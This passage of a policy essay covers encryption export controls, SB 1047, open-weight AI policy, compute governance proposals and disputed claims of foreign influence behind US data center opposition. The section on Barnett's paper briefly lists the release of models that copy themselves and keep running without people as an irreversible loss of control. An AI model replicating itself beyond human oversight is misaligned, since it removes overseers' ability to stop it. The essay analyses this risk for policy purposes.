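On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech because they required scientists to get permission before publishing. Officials could refuse whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline once a case reached the president, and no court could review the final decision.

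On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would lift most of the controls. The litigation gave officials a reason to settle but had not forced them to, and a judge had dismissed a similar challenge by Karn.

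The opinion would also be an uncertain defense for anyone publishing an AI model. The judges protected source code partly because programmers write it for other people to read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

### Who ended the controls

The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in steps. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they worked on systems for recovering keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition. The rules of January 14, 2000, let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad and lifted most controls on published source code. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale and could refuse sales to foreign governments, armed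 forces and countries of concern.

Industry probably did the most to bring about these changes. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) attributes the new rules to a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. A 1998 study projected that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. A majority of the House, 258 members, sponsored a bill to relax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no action on the 1999 bills after they left committee. Congress therefore never forced the change, but the White House could see that it might.

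The companies' argument depended on foreign competition. A June 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, with quality comparable to American ones. If foreigners had been unable to buy strong encryption elsewhere, the controls would have protected American intelligence and cost American companies fewer sales. On its own page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the university credits the survey with "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. That is plausible, but the survey came out only three months before the announcement, after years of pressure.

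The export controls on encryption lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared, so foreign availability alone did not end them. During that time, advocates kept the issue under debate and argued that the controls were unconstitutional. Their clearest achievement in the final rules was the freedom to publish source code, which mattered more to academics and volunteers than to large software companies. They had more influence in defeating Clipper, which industry and the public might otherwise have paid little attention to.

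The controls also had some effect while they lasted. Most people use the encryption that comes with their software, so weak export versions kept many conversations readable even though PGP was free. A government can slow the everyday use of a published technology for years, but it can't stop a determined user from getting it.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 campaigners used similar arguments against SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut the models down. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so open-source advocates feared that the bill's first version would effectively ban the release of large open-weight models.

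The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator organized opposition among founders. Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. The legislature passed the amended bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

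The amendments are the best evidence of the open-source advocates' influence, since they addressed a specific complaint. The veto is harder to attribute to them. Newsom had said that month that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, so he knew their argument. But in his veto message he mainly objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. He also had an interest in keeping AI companies in California. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

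Even if SB 1047 had become law, California could have sued a company that did business there but would have had little power over a Chinese developer that published its model weights from China.

### American and Chinese policy on open weights

The federal government has mostly encouraged open release. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting the release of model weights and recommended monitoring the risks. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule on chips and AI models would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest open model, so the release of a larger open model would have exempted more closed ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule. In its AI Action Plan of July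 2025, it called for leading American open models and left the decision to release to developers.

China's government also promotes open release. A State Council plan of August 2025 supported open-source AI and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to it. The government is aware of the risks, since a state-backed safety framework warned the next month that flaws in open models could spread and that the models could help criminals. Chinese companies don't release all their models openly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service.

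Open release can give an army a model that its maker would not sell to it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work, although Meta's license prohibited military use. Within days Meta made Llama available to American defense agencies and contractors.

Some critics of military AI doubt that withholding weights helps. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the security case for withholding them "unsubstantiated." They argue that attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a closed model, and that the personal data inside commercial models, open or closed, could help armies find targets. They would prefer to keep such data out of the models. Their warning about personal data is sound, but they overstate the similarity between open and closed models.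 Extracting pieces of a closed model takes skill and repeated access, which the developer can cut off. Someone who downloads the weights permanently has the whole model and can train away its safeguards.

### A four-month lead

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open model that scored highest on its index of many benchmarks and found the last date when no closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one raised the estimate to six months. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

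The true gap is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and some companies don't release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was well ahead of both. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

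When open models are only a few months behind the best American ones, one country can achieve much less by holding back. If every American company stopped today and open developers elsewhere kept their present pace, those developers would publish a model as good as today's best in about four months, and then better ones. Each new advance would arrive about four months later than it otherwise would have, however long the American companies waited. The delay would be longer if the open developers depend on American research or train their models on the outputs of American models.

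In four months, software companies could use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good one. But four months is far too short for diplomacy. The experts working on autonomous weapons in Geneva have two years just to develop a text.

Restraint by two countries would delay development much longer than restraint by one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. On those rough figures, persuading the second government would add about 18 months, three times the delay from persuading the first.

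### How the option to restrain AI could disappear

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to use that ability. Barnett and Scher's group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In the paper, Barnett calls only for steps that would keep a halt possible, so that governments would be able to ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that would make the limit useless.

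The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Together, those chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so they could just hold a model of that size.

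Even if a model is never published, training leaves copies of its weights on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model if they want to be sure that nobody is using it. Campaigns over whether to release a model therefore come after the best opportunity to act.

The paper lists 15 ways of losing the option and rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

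- steady improvement in training methods
- a new and much more efficient kind of AI
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can copy themselves and keep running without people

Three of the four problems it considers reversible are political: company lobbying, states' refusal to accept inspectors, and weak enforcement. A campaign that changes a government's mind late could still reverse those, but it could not reverse an open release of the technology.

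Three control points remain. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, where governments can find it. Almost all advanced chips come from a few factories, which depend on a handful of suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. Inspectors could also monitor how chips are used, though the tools for this are still prototypes. Barnett recommends tracking chips with built-in location checks, limiting the spread of chipmaking equipment, and selling small customers remote access instead of chips.

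Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return and takes this as a reason to act early. That argument would apply at any time, so it can't show that the point is near. The recommendations have to be justified by the small burden they impose, and some of them aren't a small burden for everyone. Universities and small companies that could no longer buy chips would depend on a few large cloud providers.

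### Scarce chips and large sites

A more optimistic reply is that frontier AI is much easier to control than encryption was. Zimmermann could write PGP on his own, but a frontier model needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips and a site that uses enormous amounts of power and is too large to hide from satellites or from neighbors who object to it. Scher and colleagues rely on the same facts when they call their treaty's limits practical to verify. This reply is right about the newest models, since governments that agreed to stop the next generation of training could probably do so.

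The level of ability at which an AI model becomes dangerous stays the same as the best models improve, while the computing power needed to reach any given level keeps falling. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Kimi took less than a tenth as much computing power to train. Its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi may have benefited from training on other models' answers, so the true difference could be smaller.

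Estimates of how fast the computing requirement falls range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At the slow rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 16, the draft treaty's limit, in about six years. At the fast rate, that would take about 19 months. Better chips would shorten both periods. Limits on memory or restrictions on research could lengthen them, but governments would find research restrictions much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

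## The claim that foreign money drives opposition to American data centers

Unlike most of the AI industry, data centers are visible to the public, and residents can ask their councils to reject them. In 2025 and 2026 Americans filled local meetings to oppose new ones, often because they feared higher electricity bills or heavy water use. By the fall of 2026 Republican leaders were blaming China for the opposition. Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling the opposition a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation) and President Trump saying "a lot of people say it's China."

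China has a motive to fund opposition to American data centers, since fewer of them would mean less computing power for American AI. The companies that need data centers also have a motive to blame China, and Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that industry groups were already doing so in early June. There is clear evidence that foreign governments joined the argument over data centers, much weaker evidence that they paid for the opposition, and very little evidence that they changed any government decision.

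### Cartoons about electricity bills

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that people in the first cluster wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments and comic strips about data centers driving up household electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake then posted the results beside real news stories about power demand. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to build believable accounts and avoid detection.

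The second cluster attacked American tariffs and technological dominance, and its operators specified that cartoons should show Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. It had links to fake accounts claiming that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. The operators used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. Only the first cluster dealt with data centers. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), an OpenAI official said that cluster appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen use its models in the data center debate.

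OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale. The researcher Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 to rank influence operations by how far their messages spread rather than how much they publish.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
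| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media |
| Five | Celebrities or other very prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and it saw no sign that they had spread beyond the operation itself. OpenAI has a stake in the issue because it needs data centers. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* mentions a $500 billion data center in Ohio that OpenAI is backing with Nvidia. That stake gives OpenAI a reason to exaggerate the operation's effect, so its finding that there was hardly any is more believable.

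However, OpenAI can see only the operators who use ChatGPT. It has reported that China's strategy for such work emphasizes Chinese open-weight models. An operation that ran one on its own machines would not appear in OpenAI's records.

X announced a similar discovery on August 27. Its safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about AI and energy policy. The posts complained that data centers strained the grid and raised bills, and some cartoons showed data center operators enriching themselves at the public's expense. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) points out that X's owner, Elon Musk, relies on data centers for his own AI businesses.

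The 200 accounts were a tenth of one percent of the network. X did not say who ran them, how many people saw their posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta thinks some of the accounts belong to the network OpenAI had already exposed. If she is right, the two announcements partly describe the same operation. She adds that Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

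DiResta used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory and is defending a field that the Trump administration has attacked, but her main comparison rests on published data. In 2022 Twitter released 705,864 tweets from six fake networks, linked to China and Iran, that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Of those tweets, 84 percent got no likes. DiResta argues that evidence of a network's effort doesn't show that it had an impact.

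### State media and a false earthquake warning

Alethea, which sells online threat monitoring, studied foreign content about data centers from January to June 2026. It found state media in Russia, China and Iran openly telling audiences that ordinary Americans were paying for the AI boom. *China Daily* ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing." Chinese-language outlets told readers at home that the American buildout was failing and China's was succeeding. Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* cites a *New York Times* account of the research, which counted about 700 mentions of data centers in the three countries' state media. Those mentions were a small fraction of what the outlets published about AI.

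The covert work Alethea describes was mostly Russian. An operation known as Storm-1516 published two fake articles about Firebird, a data center in Armenia that uses Nvidia chips. One, on a site imitating TechCrunch, warned of a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes a later fake video, presented as an Iranian message, that threatened strikes on the same site. Posts sharing the video drew more than 1.6 million views, the best evidence that a fabricated story about a data center can reach a large audience, though views don't show that viewers believed it. The video also played on fear of war in Armenia, which is quite different from persuading a county board in Virginia.

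Some foreign content probably had no political purpose. Alethea found that people in Bangladesh were anonymously running Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", which shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centers. Popular outrage attracts clicks, which can earn money. Alethea has a commercial reason to present this content as a threat, since the web page with its findings also invites companies to buy its services. Alethea does not measure whether the content changed anyone's opinion.

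Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, attacked American data centers and dismissed OpenAI's findings, insisting that the opposition was "organic." Propagandists can repeat true statements for their own reasons, so Rybar's support for that view is not evidence against it.

### An American in Shanghai and a Swiss in Wyoming

The claims about foreign money come mainly from *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on May 18, 2026, by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin and American leadership in computing. Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, wrote the report. Popular Information points out that he once worked for Riot Platforms, a company that owns large data centers and has sponsored the institute's annual summit.

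The report groups foreign state media with two sources of private money. Chinese government money would mean that a rival state was paying to slow the United States. A Swiss billionaire's grant to a climate group is also foreign money, but it doesn't necessarily involve a rival state. If an American living in China spends his own fortune, the money is foreign only in that it comes from abroad, unless Beijing supplies it or directs how he uses it.

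That American is Neville Roy Singham, a Marxist who sold his consulting firm, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017 and moved his business operations to Shanghai. He gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Groups in his network have supplied roughly a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar organization that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation found that the network coordinated its output and closely followed Chinese government positions. He also shared an office with a Chinese media company that promotes China abroad.

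This is strong evidence of sympathy for Beijing and cooperation with it, but not of funding from Beijing. The sale of Thoughtworks could account for the $278 million. The institute cites a Delhi police document that calls the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster," but the document lists charges in a case about an Indian news site, and no U.S. court has confirmed the claim.

The institute also doesn't say how much of Singham's money went to campaigns against data centers. Its oldest example is a 2021 paper about chips and the technology rivalry with China. CodePink's article attacking Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Wyoming appeared in January 2026. Masley observes that nearly all of the network's material on data centers dates from mid-2025 or later, by which time local opposition had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

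The European donors include Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss citizen who has lived in Wyoming for decades, and the Oak Foundation in Geneva. The institute says that foreign-tied charities have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion, and that a "significant portion" now goes to the organizations leading the campaign against data centers. Most of that money was for climate, conservation, health and other causes, and the donors gave much of it before the data center boom began.

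In an April 2026 report, the American Energy Institute, which promotes domestic energy production, found that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion, and it includes money given for all purposes. Spread evenly over ten years, roughly the period of most of the grants, it comes to $325,000 per group per year. The American Energy Institute may have missed some recipients, but these figures make it hard to call the funding "significant."

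The Bitcoin Policy Institute tries to link the money to a bill. On December 8, 2025, more than 230 organizations signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. The institute names six signatories that receive money from Wyss or Oak, directly or through an affiliate. Without those six, the letter would still have had more than 220 signatories. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill 107 days later, and the institute treats this speed as a sign of coordination. But advocacy groups write such letters to get bills introduced, and three and a half months is not unusually fast.

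Oak's supposed link to Beijing is weaker still. Oak gave money, including a $1 million grant in 2018, to reduce pollution from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building railways, ports and power stations abroad. A foundation worried about the climate had an obvious reason to fund that work, which has nothing to do with American data centers.

FARA also treats living abroad differently from having foreign citizenship. Someone outside the United States can be a foreign principal unless he is a U.S. citizen whose permanent home is in the country. Singham could therefore qualify although he is American, while Wyss might not. Even if a donor does qualify, taking his money would not by itself require a group to register.

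### Letters to investigators

In early June 2026 the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and two White House advisers to brief them by June 18 on propaganda by China, Russia and Iran against American AI. On June 10 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation, and on July 21 Representative Gooden, a Texas Republican, raised similar questions in a letter to the department (Gooden 2026). In September Lyman testified to a House subcommittee.

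The letters add little independent evidence. All three cite the Bitcoin Policy Institute. Gooden also cites OpenAI, and the committee relied on Power the Future, whose report concerned European donors. Cotton blamed "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party." He said investigations had found that Beijing was paying for Singham's network, although the institute had cited only the charges in Delhi. He also brought up the $2 billion without mentioning that it came from Europeans, so a reader could easily mistake it for Chinese money. He acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy and natural resources. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) quotes Sanders's reply that Cotton should talk to people in small Republican towns.

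Singham himself faces a more serious problem. *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (Lynch and Jacobs, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury in New York is looking into him. Prosecutors began with possible FARA violations, then widened the case to include whether he moved money unlawfully through his nonprofits and lied on their tax forms. If they prove any of this, it will reveal a good deal about who was behind the network, but it won't show that the network changed a decision about a data center. House committees were also pursuing Singham by September 2025, months before the institute's report, so the investigation may have little to do with the argument over data centers.

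### AI safety researchers under suspicion

The institute and Cotton objected to a panel on the dangers of advanced AI that Sanders hosted on April 29, 2026. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Xue Lan, of China's expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute called the event "the culmination of an influence campaign." The institute showed that both men have written for or appeared in state media and that Xue advises the Chinese government, but it did not show that either had influenced Sanders.

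The dates don't support the institute's case. Sanders had called for a moratorium in December 2025 and introduced his bill in March, before the panel met. The institute also says that Xue criticized American chip controls on Chinese television less than three months before the panel, but the dates it gives are 14 months apart. The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China. Beijing has campaigned against that kind of restriction, which makes a Chinese influence campaign an unlikely source of the bill.

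AI safety groups had faced similar accusations earlier. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, was doing political work in the United States without registering as a foreign agent. The legal question was fair, since the center is foreign and studies American policy. But much of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. The department is not known to have acted on the request.

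Disclosure lets a government hear from foreign experts and also know who pays them. Treating attendance at a panel as evidence of foreign control would make it harder to hold talks with China about AI, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute itself says such talks may one day be necessary.

### How opposition grew

The polling company Heatmap found registered voters evenly split in August 2025 on whether they would accept a data center near them. By May 2026, 21 percent were in favor and 71 percent were opposed. Gallup also found 71 percent opposed in March. The University of Pennsylvania found 49 percent opposed in February and March and 61 percent in early August. The 22-point gap between Gallup's and Pennsylvania's results at about the same time shows how much the answer depends on the question and the sample. But Heatmap and Pennsylvania, the two pollsters that asked again, both found a large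 rise in opposition.

The United States has about 170 million registered voters, so moving a poll by one percentage point means changing about 1.7 million people's minds. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, so they cannot explain a swing of tens of points. State media reached more people, but what they said about electricity prices was already in the American press.

The opposition also crosses party lines. Fortune (2026) reports that 75 percent of Democrats and about 63 percent of Republicans in the Gallup poll opposed data center construction. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, says Republicans lead 55 percent of the opposition. Support for building is bipartisan too. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked Sanders's bill because they thought it would help China win the AI race.

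Higher electricity bills are a simpler explanation for opposition to data centers than a Chinese campaign, which would have had to persuade voters who distrust China as well as those who distrust technology companies. In an Ipsos poll, 77 percent of respondents were concerned that data centers would raise electricity prices. Foreign influence is still possible, and it can work on both parties at once.

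### Twenty-one campaigns and 75 projects

The best case for an effect comes from the institute's second report, published in June. It examined the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party whose leaders overlap heavily with the executives of Singham's nonprofits. In *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, Lyman counts 21 local campaigns in 14 states that the party took part in. These campaigns involved about $23.6 billion of stalled investment, with ten moratoria, one permanent ban and four projects that officials rejected or developers withdrew.

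Data Center Watch, which the AI security firm 10a Labs runs, tracks projects that meet local opposition of any kind. It counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers or officials had delayed or canceled in early 2026. Dividing the two dollar figures would suggest that the PSL was behind 18 percent of the stalled investment, but they measure different things:

- Data Center Watch counted a project whoever opposed it. The institute counted only campaigns the party had joined, even if it played a minor part.
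- The periods differ. The institute's list includes Tucson's Project Blue, which the city council rejected in August 2025, before the period Data Center Watch covered.
- Some projects may be on both lists, so the totals cannot simply be added or subtracted.
- Both totals combine delays with cancellations and use the full value of a project, even if it is only a few months late. Project Blue, worth $3.6 billion, is going ahead on land outside the city.

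Even if all 21 of the party's campaigns targeted different projects on Data Center Watch's list, more than 50 of the 75 projects would have stalled without any PSL campaign that the institute could find. The opposition can therefore succeed without the party.

The party made a visible difference in at least one place, Prince George's County, Maryland, where the local public radio station described it as leading the fight against data centers. Its members trained residents to canvass, gathered 20,000 signatures on a petition, and brought large crowds to meetings, and the county executive paused permits. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a residents' group led the campaign and the party only supported it. Journalists had also exposed the secrecy agreements behind that project.

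The money is harder to trace. The institute did not show that Singham pays the PSL, which dates from 2004, long before he built his network. Crediting foreign money with the pause in Maryland would require evidence that the party depended on that money, that residents wouldn't have organized without the party, and that the county executive wouldn't have acted anyway. So far, the best evidence concerns the party's role in organizing residents.

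### Masley's case and a reply

Masley has no obvious reason to defend the people who want to block data centers, because he disagrees with them. He thinks careless American journalism caused much of the alarm. Google searches for "AI water" first jumped in May 2025, the month Bloomberg and the *New York Times* published prominent stories on the subject. He also argues that Americans often oppose large new buildings, and that developers cancel about 30 percent of proposed solar and wind projects too, partly because neighbors oppose them.

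Masley gives weight to specialists' views. He quotes Linvill's group at Clemson as saying "We haven't found much," and experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted the claims about funding. He also cites an earlier Chinese operation, in which fake accounts posing as Texans attacked plans for a rare earth processing plant in 2022. The security firm Mandiant found that the accounts got little engagement. OpenAI uses the same episode to show that Chinese operators target industries Beijing cares about. Both readings are right, because the operators had a clear aim and failed to achieve it.

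The best reply to Masley is that the most successful covert operations are the hardest to find. Investigators have seen careless operators who used an American chatbot and had no audience, and Linvill himself suggested that a serious Chinese operation wouldn't have used ChatGPT. East Germany's funding of the German Peace Union became well documented only after East German records opened. National polls may also miss the effects of foreign influence, because a zoning decision can depend on a few votes. A handful of experienced organizers, like those in Maryland, could turn existing anger into a defeat for the developer, which could serve Beijing's interests even if Beijing hadn't directed them.

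This reply gives a good reason to investigate, and to look at particular counties instead of counting posts. It also means Masley is a little too confident in calling the effect negligible. But secrecy isn't evidence of success, since the same argument would apply to any campaign a rival might like. Opposition also succeeded in many places where nobody has found an organizer with foreign ties. On present evidence, foreign activity probably had close to no effect on national opinion and at most a small effect on a few local decisions.

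### The bans, and what the accusation changed

Local governments passed nearly all of the moratoria known to have taken effect by mid-2026. In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute counted at least 54 in towns and counties, with nine more under consideration. *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash* (Eastman, 2026) adds a one-year ban in Seattle and a voter-approved ban in a California city. Maine came closest to a statewide moratorium that spring. Its legislature passed an 18-month freeze on sites using more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24 and legislators failed to override her. The Sanders bill has not become law.

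Investigators have published little since September to support the accusation. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were looking into whether China was behind false information about data centers. In early October Popular Information found no evidence that foreign efforts had meaningfully shaped public opinion. Lyman himself had written that much of the opposition was "indisputably authentic."

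The accusation has hurt some of its targets. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a huge data center in Utah, said on television that local activists were proxies for the Chinese government. One of them, the Democratic political consultant Gabi Finlayson, told NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, "We are certainly not a Chinese cell." On June 25 O'Leary admitted that he had no evidence that she or the others he named had taken Chinese money. Fox News broadcast a correction, and most of the people he named sued him for defamation.

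In the earlier formula for covert support, discovery discredits the campaign and so makes restraint less likely. There is no sign of that here. Opposition in the Pennsylvania poll rose by 12 points during the months when the accusation was spreading, though it might have risen more without the accusation. As with the nuclear freeze, a charge of foreign manipulation did not stop a popular campaign, but it did make some Americans defend themselves over money they had never received.

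The accusation has led to letters, a hearing and more attention to Singham, but no known change in the rules for building data centers. It also hasn't stopped new proposals to restrict the centers. In mid-November Representative Maxine Dexter filed a bill to ban data centers on land that the Interior Department and the Forest Service manage. According to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who has repeatedly blamed foreign propaganda for the opposition, has tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Burgum says his ethics filings are "clean as a whistle." Some Democrats who will take over congressional committees in January want to investigate the administration's financial ties to AI.
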